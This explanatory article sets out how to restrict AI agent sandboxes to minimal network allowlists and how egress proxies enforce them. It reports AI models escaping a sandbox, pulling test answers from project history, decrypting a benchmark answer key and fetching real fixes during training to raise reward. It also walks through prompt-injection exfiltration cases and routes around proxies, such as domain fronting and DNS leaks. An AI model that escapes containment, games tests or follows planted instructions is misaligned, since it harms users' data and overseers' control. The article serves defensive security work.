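# Minimal-egress policy for AI agents: starting from the model provider's domain and adding others on demand

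## What is a minimal-egress policy, and what does it protect against?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can execute commands, read files and call outside services as well as produce text. A program called the agent loop sends the model a task and some context. When the model requests an action, such as running a command or opening a file, the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way, as do general office agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which runs code for people who may never write any themselves.

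An agent's commands have real effects, so careful operators run them in a sandbox, which is a container, virtual machine or operating-system boundary. Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, such as an upload or a request for a web page or software library. An allowlist names the destinations the sandbox may reach, usually as domains such as pypi.org. It is used with default deny, which means the sandbox blocks every connection unless a rule permits it. A blocklist instead permits every connection except those to the destinations it names.

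A minimal-egress policy starts by blocking an agent's sandbox from reaching anything on the network, or anything except its model provider's domain, and then allows other domains one at a time when a task needs them.

If the agent loop runs inside the sandbox, it has to reach the model from there, so the list must start with one entry, the model company's domain (the provider domain, for example api.anthropic.com). If the loop runs outside, the list can start empty. Suppose someone then asks the agent to repair a Python program. The agent can read the code, edit it and run the tests without network access. If a test needs a library that the sandbox lacks, the download fails, and someone decides whether to allow the registry that supplies it, while the rest of the internet stays blocked.

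### How a planted instruction becomes a leak

The main threat involves prompt injection and exfiltration. Prompt injection is text, placed in content the agent reads, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. Exfiltration is sending data to a party who should not have it. *Agent internet access*, OpenAI's documentation for Codex's network settings, gives an example that combines the two.

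A user asks Codex to fix an issue and gives it the issue's address on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code and bug reports. On a public project, a stranger may have written the report. Here, the report describes an ordinary-looking error and asks the reader to run a short script and provide the output. The script sends an outside server information about the latest commit (the most recent recorded change to the code). Codex fetches the issue, treats the request as part of the job and runs the script, which gives the attacker the data.

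A minimal-egress policy blocks only the last step of that chain. The model still follows the text in the issue, and the script still runs and reads the commit. But when the script tries to connect to a server that isn't on the allowlist, the sandbox refuses, and the data isn't sent. This protection fails if the attacker can use any destination on the list to get the data out, which is a good reason to keep the list short. When OpenAI introduced internet access for Codex in June 2025, it also offered a ready-made list of common software sources. Simon Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, counted 71 domains on it and remarked that any of them might provide an unexpected way to get data out.

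Limiting egress also limits what comes in, because a sandbox must send a request before it can download anything. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a user who asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's introductory notes telling the AI to download a program from the attacker's site and run it. Running the program does the damage, even if no data leaves the sandbox. If the allowlist contained only the project-hosting site, the agent would still read the attacker's instruction, but the download would fail. An attacker who could store the program on the hosting site would get past this restriction. OpenAI also lists malware, vulnerable code and content with licence restrictions among the risks of internet access, alongside injection and exfiltration.

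Stopping the attack earlier, when the model reads the planted text, would be better, but nobody knows how to do it reliably. Willison (2025) explains why in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but the operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so it has no dependable way to rank instructions by their origin. Dehghantanha therefore advises operators to treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. On that assumption, at least one control has to sit between the model's decisions and their effects.

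### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", an agent is open to this kind of theft when it has what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching the private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without untrusted content the attacker has no way to address the model. An agent that cannot communicate externally may still collect the data, but it cannot send it to the attacker.

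Outward communication is usually the easiest of these to give up. Willison notes that access to private data is one of the most common purposes of tools. Untrusted content is hard to keep out of useful work, because a coding agent reads bug reports and the documentation of other people's libraries, and an agent with access to email reads whatever anyone sends. But many tasks need network access to only a few destinations, and some need none.

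Willison lists more than a dozen cases from April 2023 onward in which researchers demonstrated that planted instructions could steal data from working products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. He reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data could be sent out. A minimal-egress policy closes the routes out of the sandbox in advance, including those that no researcher has found yet.

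Each domain that an operator adds reopens a route by which data can leave, which slightly weakens the policy. Other routes were never covered. Willison calls the ways a tool might leak data almost limitless, and mentions calling an outside service, loading an image and showing a link that the user clicks. A rule on the sandbox's network governs only traffic that starts in the sandbox, but an agent may also have connectors, which are tools that link it to outside services by a separate route. An empty allowlist on the sandbox would not have helped in one case that Willison describes, where a single GitHub connector supplied the whole trifecta. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code, and publish proposed changes that contained the private material.

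### Three sources of risk

An agent can also do harm without planted instructions. Anthropic's engineering account of its agents, *How we contain Claude across products*, groups the risks by where they begin.

User misuse means that a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. They may ask it to bypass a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they do not understand. Model misbehaviour means that the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were running on and decrypt its answer key. External attackers work through tools, files or the network, and their methods include prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

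Anthropic does not expect misbehaviour to disappear as models improve. Weaker models tend to fail in obvious ways because they misunderstand the situation, while stronger models fail less often but are better at finding routes to a goal that their designers did not foresee, often around restrictions that nobody had thought to spell out. Default deny suits this problem rather well because it blocks destinations that nobody thought about.

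The network rule blocks a forbidden connection whether it comes from a careless user's upload, a model's unrequested attempt to fetch something from the web, or an attacker's attempt to steal data. It does not prevent harm that needs no such connection. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an organisation that gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The remedy is narrower write permission, for which a domain allowlist is no substitute.

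### The February 2026 exercise

Anthropic's evidence for a limit outside the model includes a controlled exercise against its own staff. In February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary collaboration and asked them to paste a prompt into Claude Code and run it. The employee did so. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps told Claude to read the file that holds the user's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude completed the exfiltration in 24 of 25 retries.

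Anthropic's model-level defences are based on the user's intent, so they can detect when a web page or a file contains instructions to do something the user never asked for. In this case the user had entered the instruction, so Anthropic's classifiers, which are models that inspect an agent's inputs or actions and flag what looks wrong, had nothing to flag. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. According to the company, the only defence that works in such a case is the environment: egress controls that block the upload regardless of intent, and file boundaries that keep the credentials out of the agent's reach.

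Anthropic got the figure of 24 in 25 by repeatedly running one prompt written by an expert, so it is weak evidence of how often this kind of phishing succeeds in general. Anthropic does not name the model or report matching runs with the network closed. The case for egress control rests on how the control works, which seems sufficient here because the upload needed a connection to an address that no sensible allowlist would contain.

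Someone later shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The prompt had previously needed a deceived employee to get it to an agent, but now an agent might find it on its own. The company added a marker string to the thread so that it would notice if anything picked up the prompt.

### What a deterministic limit adds

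The figures for model-level defences in the same post are much more reassuring. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark tests how susceptible a model is to prompt injection. In this benchmark, attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 succeed roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. These figures don't contradict the exercise, because the benchmark covers attacks that the model has some chance of recognising, while the phished employee's prompt gave it very little to recognise.

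The benchmark figures alone show why a low failure rate is not enough. An attacker who fails can try again, and persistence raises the success rate about fiftyfold. Even an attacker who never adapts can succeed through scale. If a planted text works once in a thousand readings and ten thousand agent sessions read it, the attacker can expect about ten successes. Other model-level defences miss more. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or stops commands in place of the user, misses roughly 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours. Willison writes that catching 95% of attacks, as some commercial products claim to do, is "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

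All these defences are probabilistic, so they make bad actions less likely but still let some through. An allowlist is deterministic. Software checks each connection's destination against a list, and the same destination always gets the same result. The prompt's wording doesn't affect the check, so an attacker can't reach a forbidden server by rephrasing the prompt or trying repeatedly. An operator can also read the list to see what the agent could reach if the other defences failed, which they can't learn from a benchmark score.

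An egress rule gives certainty only about the destinations it checks. It cannot prevent misuse of an allowed destination, and Anthropic had a case in which data left through the model provider's domain. Operators therefore still need some probabilistic defence for the traffic the list permits. Anthropic advises designing the containment first and then steering the model's behaviour inside it. An operator who has bounded the damage can supervise less. Anthropic supplies a reference container for Claude Code so that the agent can run without a person approving each action.

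### An old rule applied to agents

A minimal-egress policy mostly combines two of the eight design principles for protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The first, least privilege, requires every program and user to operate with only the privileges needed for the job. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but Saltzer and Schroeder observed that it also gives designers a basis for deciding where to install "firewalls". The second, fail-safe defaults, which they traced to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, means that access is denied unless it is permitted, so the designer has to argue why something should be accessible.

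Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for the second principle is based on what happens when someone makes a mistake, and it applies almost unchanged to an agent's network. If an operator forgets to put a package registry on an allowlist, the installation fails and they soon find out, whereas leaving a hostile domain off a blocklist causes no visible failure, so they may learn of the gap only after a loss. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls the goal confinement, which it defines as allowing a borrowed program to have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. They also warn that protection becomes much more complex once authorisations have to change during use, and more so when the running programs themselves request the changes, which is relevant to adding domains on demand.

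The default later became a formal network control, SC-7(5) in NIST Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces the Revision 4 wording, under which a system denies network traffic by default and allows it by exception at the interfaces where the organisation manages its boundary. The control applies to both inbound and outbound traffic and belongs to the baselines for moderate- and high-impact systems. It is intended to allow only essential and approved connections. The Revision 5 text in myctrl.tools' *SC-7 (05) Boundary Protection* also lets an organisation apply the rule to particular systems, which could include an agent's sandbox.

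Government guidance for agents now includes the principles behind a minimal-egress policy, though not quite the policy itself. On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, to limit privileges to the minimum for the task, to widen access in phases and to build in fail-safe defaults. They list network egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that call for human review or approval, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

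The six agencies do not explicitly say that an agent's network should deny by default. They recommend an approved list for tools, but the hard constraints they suggest for agents include deny lists, which Saltzer and Schroeder argued against using as a default. An organisation that wants to cite an explicit network rule can use SC-7(5), and can cite the 2026 guidance for the reasons to apply it to agents.

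## Where should the allowlist start, and what do current products do?

An allowlist can start empty if the agent loop runs outside the sandbox, but a loop running inside needs access to the model provider's domain or some other route to the model.

### Where the agent loop runs

Claude Cowork has used both arrangements. In the first version, Anthropic ran both the agent loop and its commands inside a virtual machine on the user's desktop, so the allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com. This design had a security advantage, because Claude ran as an ordinary user of the virtual machine and no program outside it had the authority to grant an exception. Claude Code, by contrast, has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get that process to run a command unsandboxed.

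Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine to make Cowork more reliable, but left code execution inside. Before the move, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. Now the loop can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the file and network access of the code the agent runs. The move also removes the original reason for letting the virtual machine reach the provider domain, although Anthropic doesn't give a shorter allowlist as a motive.

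Claude Code and Codex also keep the loop outside the sandbox when they run on a user's own machine. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. Codex's local sandbox limits the commands that the model generates, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. Both can therefore start with an empty allowlist. One sample configuration in OpenAI's *Permissions* allows only api.openai.com, but Codex doesn't need that entry to run. The rule governs local commands, so it would mainly help a project whose own code calls OpenAI's API.

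A relay lets the agent loop run inside the sandbox without putting the provider's domain on the allowlist. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents, describes SplitBench, in which the agent's sandbox has no direct route out. A separate relay server adds the provider credentials to the agent's model requests and forwards them to the model. By default it forwards nothing else, which is much narrower than opening the whole domain. Each task declares its own list of further domains, and if that list is empty, the relay is the only way out.

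When the sandbox does contain the agent's loop, the operator has to allow the provider that the agent uses. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, is a sandbox that supports several agents. According to NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, OpenShell's default policy works for Claude Code without changes but blocks Codex's calls to its model until the user supplies a policy with OpenAI's addresses.

In May 2026, Docker's *Policies* described a "Locked Down" preset for Docker Sandboxes that blocked all traffic, including to model providers, unless the user allowed it. By December 2026, according to *Local policy*, the preset still had no allow rules of its own, but a kit, which supplies settings for a sandbox, could add them. Docker's built-in kits for particular agents can open the addresses those agents need, so a Locked Down sandbox with such a kit can start with only the model provider allowed.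 The kit may add other rules too, so the resulting list is worth checking.

### Anthropic's phased advice

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a container on the company's servers. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, an article in its help centre, recommends widening that container's network access in three steps:

1. Start with network access off. Claude can still run code and create files, using the software already in the container.
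2. Allow package managers, the programs (such as pip and npm) that download software libraries. This considerably expands what Claude can build.
3. Add specific domains as the business requires, and keep track of what the list permits.

Anthropic suggests this sequence for organisations "taking a more cautious approach". It also says that Claude is most powerful with network access, because it can install new packages, fetch current data and use web services, and that organisations comfortable with the risk can allow vetted, trusted domains from the start. This more permissive approach still uses an allowlist. Anthropic also offers an "All domains" setting, which blocks only domains on a legal blocklist, but calls it the riskiest option.

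The first step leaves much office work unaffected. Claude can build a budget spreadsheet, turn a document into a presentation or analyse an uploaded data file with software already in the container. Connectors can still communicate whatever the network setting, so an organisation has to review them separately. Anthropic therefore overstates the protection when it claims that turning the network off eliminates the risk of a leak "entirely", though it acknowledges the connector exception in a note in the same article.

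Anthropic suggests moving through the steps as a team "builds confidence", which seems a weak test, since a team that has seen no incidents may have failed to notice a leak. The business requirement in the third step is a better reason to add a domain, and would work equally well for the second step.

GitHub gives similar advice for its Agentic Workflows, in which agents automate jobs in a software project. Its *Network Permissions* recommends starting with a list called "defaults" and adding specific requirements incrementally. The default list already covers basic infrastructure such as security certificates, Ubuntu, common package mirrors and Microsoft sources.

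### Defaults in current products

The table shows what an agent's commands can reach by default. It covers the products already described and adds Claude Code on the web, documented in Anthropic's *cloud environments*, and the Copilot coding agent, whose firewall GitHub documents separately from Agentic Workflows. Where known, a date shows which version of the documentation an entry reflects.

| Product | Network access at the start | Documentation |
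|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, Free, Pro and Max plans | On, for packages from approved sources | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| claude.ai, Team plan | Unclear: both "off" and "package managers only" appear | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| claude.ai, Enterprise plan | Off for new organisations | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Code, local | No sandbox until the user enables it; then no domains, with a prompt for each new one | Anthropic |
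| Claude Code on the web | Package registries and the other domains on Anthropic's default list | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Codex cloud | Full internet during setup, then none for the agent | OpenAI |
| Codex, local | None; commands that need the network require approval | OpenAI |
| Copilot coding agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of software sources | GitHub, April 2026 |
| Docker Sandboxes | The user chooses Open, Balanced or Locked Down | Docker, December 2026 |
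| NVIDIA OpenShell | 22 hosts, each open only to named programs | NVIDIA, March 2026 |

Anthropic's help article gives conflicting defaults for network access on the Team plan. The availability section lists it as disabled by default, but according to the instructions for enabling the feature, Team organisations start with access to package managers. A list of options for both Team and Enterprise marks "package managers only" as the default, which may mean the default once an owner has turned on network access. Owners on either plan should check the setting itself.

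Local Claude Code's empty starting list protects only people who have enabled the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

Codex cloud first runs setup scripts with full internet access to install a project's known dependencies. This addresses one of the main objections to an empty allowlist, that software projects usually need libraries. OpenAI then removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts, and the agent runs offline by default. Willison called it sensible to keep access off and offer an allowlist to people who turn it on.

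In Claude Code on the web, by contrast, package installs in a setup script had the same network access as the rest of the session in July 2026, so they failed if the user chose "None", according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. By November 2026, users could change the network setting of a running session on Anthropic's servers, with the change taking effect within about a minute. A user could then let Claude install the libraries and block access to the package registries afterwards, but would have to remember to do it.

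An "off" setting usually leaves another route open. In July, a Claude Code on the web session set to "None" could still reach Anthropic's API, and GitHub operations went through a separate proxy. Codex's local web search also works when its commands have no network access. By default, it returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but advises treating the results as untrusted. The agent can still read text from strangers, even though its commands can't send anything out.

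GitHub's recommended list for Copilot covers operating-system packages, container registries, the package registries for twelve programming languages, certificate authorities and the hosts that supply browsers for the testing tool Playwright. GitHub warns that turning the list off is likely to increase the risk of unauthorised access to external resources. This seems backwards, because if the firewall stays on, turning the list off reduces the number of hosts the agent can reach.

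### How long a "minimal" list can be

A provider-only list can have a single entry. OpenShell's default policy has 22 distinct hosts, OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset has 71 by Willison's count, and Anthropic's default list for Claude Code on the web had 202 in July 2026. For an experiment on coding agents, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, adapted Anthropic's list into one of 205 domains and added the address of the company whose agent they were testing. The strictest of their three policies used this list and denied all other domains by default, though few people would call 205 domains minimal.

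The number of entries is only a rough measure of exposure. An operator has to look at what the entries allow, which can differ greatly between two lists of the same length. Anthropic's list is longer partly because many sites appear twice, with and without "www". But 14 of its entries are wildcards, which admit every subdomain, and one of them, *.amazonaws.com, covers a huge range of services that Amazon runs for its cloud customers. OpenAI's preset is shorter but includes google.com and microsoft.com.

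The labels can also mislead. The checkbox that enables Anthropic's default list is labeled "Allow package managers", but in July the list also included cloud platforms, font servers, and monitoring services such as Sentry and Datadog. Someone who ticked the box to let an agent install a Python library would have allowed all 202 entries, only eight of which were in the Python group.

A long allowlist can still leave out domains that a task needs. Davidovich and colleagues ran their agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and checked which domains the official solutions used. Only 36 tasks needed any, and together they used 30 distinct domains. Just nine of those were on the 205-domain list. The researchers deliberately left off the other 21 to avoid fitting the list to the test.

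The gap mattered less than one would expect from these figures. Blocked domains alone made only one task impossible, because an agent could usually find an equivalent on an allowed host. For example, it could get packages for the statistics language R from a channel of the Conda package system when CRAN, R's usual archive, was blocked. Of the 89 tasks, 53 had a known solution that used no network, and a list of 30 domains would have served the official solutions to the rest. Agents may choose other solutions that use the network more, but this is still good evidence for choosing domains to fit the task.

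A preset can cover a single programming language instead of all of them. GitHub's Agentic Workflows has separate presets for more than a dozen languages and tools, so the operator of a Python project can allow "python" and leave out Java, Ruby and the others. The allowlist then has far fewer entries than it would with an all-language preset, and the operator keeps most of the convenience.

### Choosing a starting point

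An empty allowlist suits work that needs only what is already in the sandbox, such as editing documents, analysing uploaded data, or changing code whose libraries a setup script has installed. Superconductor, a service for running coding agents, recommends its "No access" mode for security-sensitive projects and for workflows that must stay cut off from outside networks. With no network access, agents can't install packages or reach external services. That matters little unless the agent has to work out as it goes which packages it needs.

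A provider-only list suits the same work when the loop has to run inside the sandbox. Superconductor's *Network sandboxing* describes an example, a "No access" mode that allows only the API of the agent's own provider and Superconductor's internal domains. The provider entry only keeps the agent running, and data can leak through it, so an operator who can move the loop outside the sandbox or use a relay has good reason to leave it out.

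Package presets are the usual compromise for coding. Anthropic describes access limited to package managers as a balance between functionality and security, and Superconductor recommends starting most projects with a custom list and its trusted package registries enabled. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes a similar setting in the web version of that coding agent, "Common dependencies", which falls between "Connections access only" and "Open internet". OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains takes trial and error, which a preset saves. But with a preset, the operator accepts many destinations on the vendor's judgement before any task has needed them. A preset for one language is therefore a better start than a general one, and an operator who can install the libraries during setup may not need either.

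Open access with monitoring suits tasks whose destinations can't be listed in advance, such as research across many websites. Docker's Open preset, Superconductor's "Full access" and the "All domains" setting in claude.ai all allow open access. Anthropic recommends that people watch Claude during code execution and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly. Docker logs the hosts that each sandbox contacts, and an operator could use that log after a trial run to write an allowlist.

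Monitoring is a poor substitute for a closed network when the agent holds private data. A person watching has to recognise the leak before it finishes, and the log may not help afterwards. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Open access is much easier to justify when the sandbox contains nothing private. The agent could still download malware or misuse an outside website, so the sandbox should be disposable and hold no credentials.

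## How is the restriction enforced?

Many agent products apply the allowlist at an egress proxy, a server outside the agent's control that receives requests from the sandbox and forwards only those the list permits. The operator also has to block every other route from the sandbox to the network, because otherwise the agent could bypass the proxy.

### One permitted request and one refused request

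Suppose the allowlist contains pypi.org, and the agent runs an installer that needs information about a library from there. On an ordinary computer, the installer would look up the name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric IP addresses, and then connect to the address. In a sandbox with an egress proxy, the proxy does the lookup:

1. The installer connects to the proxy and asks it to open a connection to pypi.org on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
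2. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist and finds a match.
3. The proxy looks up the name and checks that the address is on the public internet.
4. The proxy connects to that address and relays data in both directions. The installer and pypi.org encrypt the data between themselves, so the proxy can't read it unless the operator has set it up to decrypt traffic.

The agent then runs a script that tries to upload a file to a server whose name isn't on the list. The script makes the same kind of request, but the proxy refuses it. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, the proxy answered such requests with HTTP status 403, the web's code for "forbidden". *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), a report on training groups of agents, describes a proxy that also gives the reason for a refusal. A quick refusal lets the tool fail at once instead of hanging.

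Refusing an unlisted domain name before looking it up is safer, because the lookup sends the name to outside DNS servers and the name itself can contain data. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, looks up an unlisted name only after a person has approved it.

The address check in step 3 covers permitted names that lead to an internal address, whether through a mistake or an attack. On Amazon's cloud, for example, a fixed internal address can give out a machine's temporary credentials. simedw's *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* describes a proxy that rejects any name leading to a private or otherwise non-public address. For other names, it connects to the exact address it checked, so a second lookup can't produce a different answer. *Tracekit Box* does the same. According to Docker's *Network policies*, an experimental version of Docker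 Sandboxes skipped the address check for explicitly allowed hosts to improve performance. Without the check, an allowed name could still lead to an internal address.

### Closing the other routes

Programs usually find a proxy through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, which are settings that a program can read when it starts. Most common tools follow these settings, but programs don't have to. simedw shows that a few lines of Python can bypass the proxy by opening a direct connection. The agent can also change the variables, so an operator who relies on them has no boundary.

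A check inside the program is stronger but still not enough. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, modifies the connection function in Node, a system for running JavaScript, so that connections made by libraries that use it are checked against the allowlist. Python code started as a separate process wouldn't use the modified function, so its connections would skip the check. For highly sensitive deployments, the paper requires operators to add network controls in the operating system's kernel.

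simedw first tried putting the agent on an internal Docker network, which has no direct route to the internet, and connecting the proxy to both that network and an outside one. This removed the obvious route but left several others. Docker still supplied a DNS service that could carry data out one lookup at a time. The agent could also reach other ports on the proxy's container, other containers on the same network and possibly services on the host machine. Firewall rules written for the older IPv4 addresses didn't cover IPv6 traffic.

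The production version adds a firewall that allows new connections only to the proxy's address and port. It drops DNS traffic, blocks access to the host except through the proxy's port, and turns IPv6 off. A program that ignores the proxy variables can't connect, so the variables no longer have any security function. They remain because they save people from configuring each tool.

If the agent and the proxy run on the same machine, the operator can tie the firewall rule to the agent's user account. Davidovich and colleagues ran their proxy at the machine's loopback address, which only programs on that machine can reach. Their firewall rejected any traffic from the agent's account that bypassed the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent had started. This works only if the agent cannot switch accounts or edit the firewall. Zarov and colleagues give their agents root access, the highest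 level of control, inside the sandbox, so they keep the network rules outside it, where the agents' root access does not apply.

Another approach gives the sandbox no network, only a channel to a proxy outside. In Claude Code, this channel is a Unix socket, which connects programs on the same machine, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The restriction also covers any scripts and programs that a command starts. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one machine, requires a random token for each sandbox because agents could see each other's sockets. The token prevents one agent from using another's proxy and permissions.

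Other Unix sockets can undo the isolation. Anthropic warns that giving a sandbox access to Docker's control socket effectively gives it access to the host. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional component to block such sockets, so an operator should check that it is installed.

Some designs add further layers. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a firewall that redirects an agent's traffic to a proxy at kernel level, so even programs not configured to use the proxy must go through it. The traffic passes through firewall rules on the host, redirection rules in the container and the proxy's own domain list. GitHub claims that an attacker would have to defeat all three to steal data. This seems overstated, because the proxy decides which domains to allow, and an attacker who gets a request past it doesn't need to defeat the rules that sent the request there.

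*SNAS* (2026), a network design for sandboxed workloads, has a more independent second check. A packet filter outside each sandbox compares every packet's destination with the policy. The egress proxy then checks the traffic again against a cryptographically signed policy, without relying on the machine that made the first check.

### What different filters can read

A filter can only base its decision on information it can read. The table compares three common levels.

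| What the filter reads | What it can base a rule on | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| IP address and port | Address and port | Sites share addresses, and addresses change |
| Host name sent to the proxy or in the TLS handshake | Host and port | The program supplies the name, and the rest of the request is hidden |
| Full request after TLS interception | Host, path, method, credential and content | The sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificates, and some programs refuse |

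An IP filter has very little information about what a connection is for. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks a coding agent's operations as they happen, gives the example of installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker, which can both appear as a connection to some IP address on port 443. Its IP filter therefore allows connections only to the loopback address and the proxy, and the proxy makes the detailed decision about what to allow.

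IP rules are also brittle because cloud services regularly change addresses. If an operator allows only a model provider's current address, the agent may stop working when the provider moves to a new one. If another customer later receives the old address, the rule will let the agent connect to that customer's server. Even a correct address can allow too much, because a handful of addresses serve thousands of domains, as the cloud company Vercel points out.

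Vercel's sandboxes instead filter by Server Name Indication (SNI), the host name that a program normally sends in its first message when starting a TLS connection. TLS is the encryption used by secure websites, and this message is sent before encryption begins. Vercel's firewall reads the name and rejects an unauthorised destination before the program can send any other data. An ordinary web proxy would break connections that don't use HTTP, such as those to some databases, but an SNI filter can handle them if they use TLS. Vercel offers rules based on IP ranges for systems that don't use TLS.

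A name-based filter relies on the name the program supplies, which can differ from the site requested inside the encrypted connection. If one hosting service handles both sites, it may deliver the request to the unlisted one, a technique known as domain fronting. Anthropic acknowledges that code in Claude Code's sandbox could use domain fronting to reach hosts outside the allowlist, because the built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic. For stronger protection, Anthropic recommends a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects each request.

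Name-based filters also can't distinguish between different uses of a permitted host. *Aegis OS* notes that an agent with access to GitHub's API could publish private code through the same host it uses for legitimate work. A filter would need to read more of the request to tell the two uses apart.

### What TLS interception adds and requires

With TLS interception, the proxy decrypts the program's request, applies its rules and sends the request on through a second encrypted connection. It can then use the HTTP method, such as GET or POST, to distinguish a request to read a page from one to upload a file. It can also allow one path on a site and refuse another.

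The proxy can control credentials too. simedw puts placeholder keys in the sandbox, and the proxy replaces them with the real ones as requests leave. The agent never has the real keys, so it can't leak them. In Claude Code on the web, Anthropic uses a dedicated proxy for git, the program developers use to track and share code changes. The sandbox holds only a credential with limited scope. The proxy checks that credential, the repository and the branch before attaching the real GitHub token, so an agent can push changes only to the branch configured for it. When a request goes to the model provider, a proxy can also check which session its credential belongs to.

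Interception requires a certificate authority, which issues the certificates that let programs verify a server's identity. The operator creates one for the proxy and installs its certificate in the sandbox. Different programs look for trusted certificates in different places, so simedw sets five environment variables. If one is missing, some program will report a TLS error, and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. The agent could then put the same unsafe setting into the code it is writing for the user, even if the change doesn't breach the sandbox.

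Some programs use certificate pinning, so they accept only particular certificates and reject the proxy's even when the operator has installed it correctly. Docker offers a bypass mode for these programs. In this mode, the proxy still checks the host and port, but it can't inject credentials or detect domain fronting. Because bypass entries are weaker than the other rules on the list, the operator should limit each one to a specific host.

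Decrypting traffic doesn't protect anything unless the proxy also checks what it decrypts. Docker's experimental version intercepted HTTPS by default, but its documentation warned that the network filter didn't inspect traffic content. An operator who needs rules on paths or methods should therefore confirm that the product supports them. Decryption also makes the proxy a more valuable target, because it handles private data and real credentials in readable form.

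### Three recent designs

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that manage systems on Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. The design denies the agent's containers all traffic by default, then allows them to reach only the cluster's DNS service, a gateway to the agent's tools, and one model endpoint. The containers have no direct route to the interface that controls Kubernetes, so the agent has to act through the tools, and the gateway can check each request. Code that the agent generates runs in separate sandboxes, which typically have no external access.

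Kubernetes' standard network rules use IP addresses, so this design needs an extension that accepts host names. According to Podala Narasimha, Azure and Google Cloud offer one, but Amazon's standard network plug-in does not, so operators on Amazon's cloud have to install Cilium, an open-source networking system, or force traffic through a proxy. Google's version still relies on IP addresses underneath and limits each host name to 50. A private connection to the model service avoids much of the difficulty, because the allowlist can then contain a private address instead of a public one.

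The sample policy's DNS rule lets the agent look up any name, and such lookups can carry data out of the cluster. Limiting lookups to the names the agent needs would reduce this risk, and having a proxy do all the lookups would remove it. Podala Narasimha supports the design with reasoning and worked examples of attacks, but reports no measurements of attack success or performance.

The rules in *Avalon-M1* came from a problem that General Reasoning, an AI company, had while training a model. The company rewarded the model for completing tasks, some of which involved repairing public software whose real repairs were available online. The researchers removed these repairs from the project history in the sandbox, then audited 66 sessions on one set of tasks and found that 24 had fetched the project or the repair from GitHub. Those 24 sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for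 the rest.

The researchers couldn't always turn the network off, because setting up a task often required downloads. They gave each sandbox its own policy, which starts with an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path and HTTP method. Presets for common package registries come next, and requests that match neither the rules nor the presets are denied. The proxy checks every request inside the encrypted connection, so a rule can apply to part of a site.

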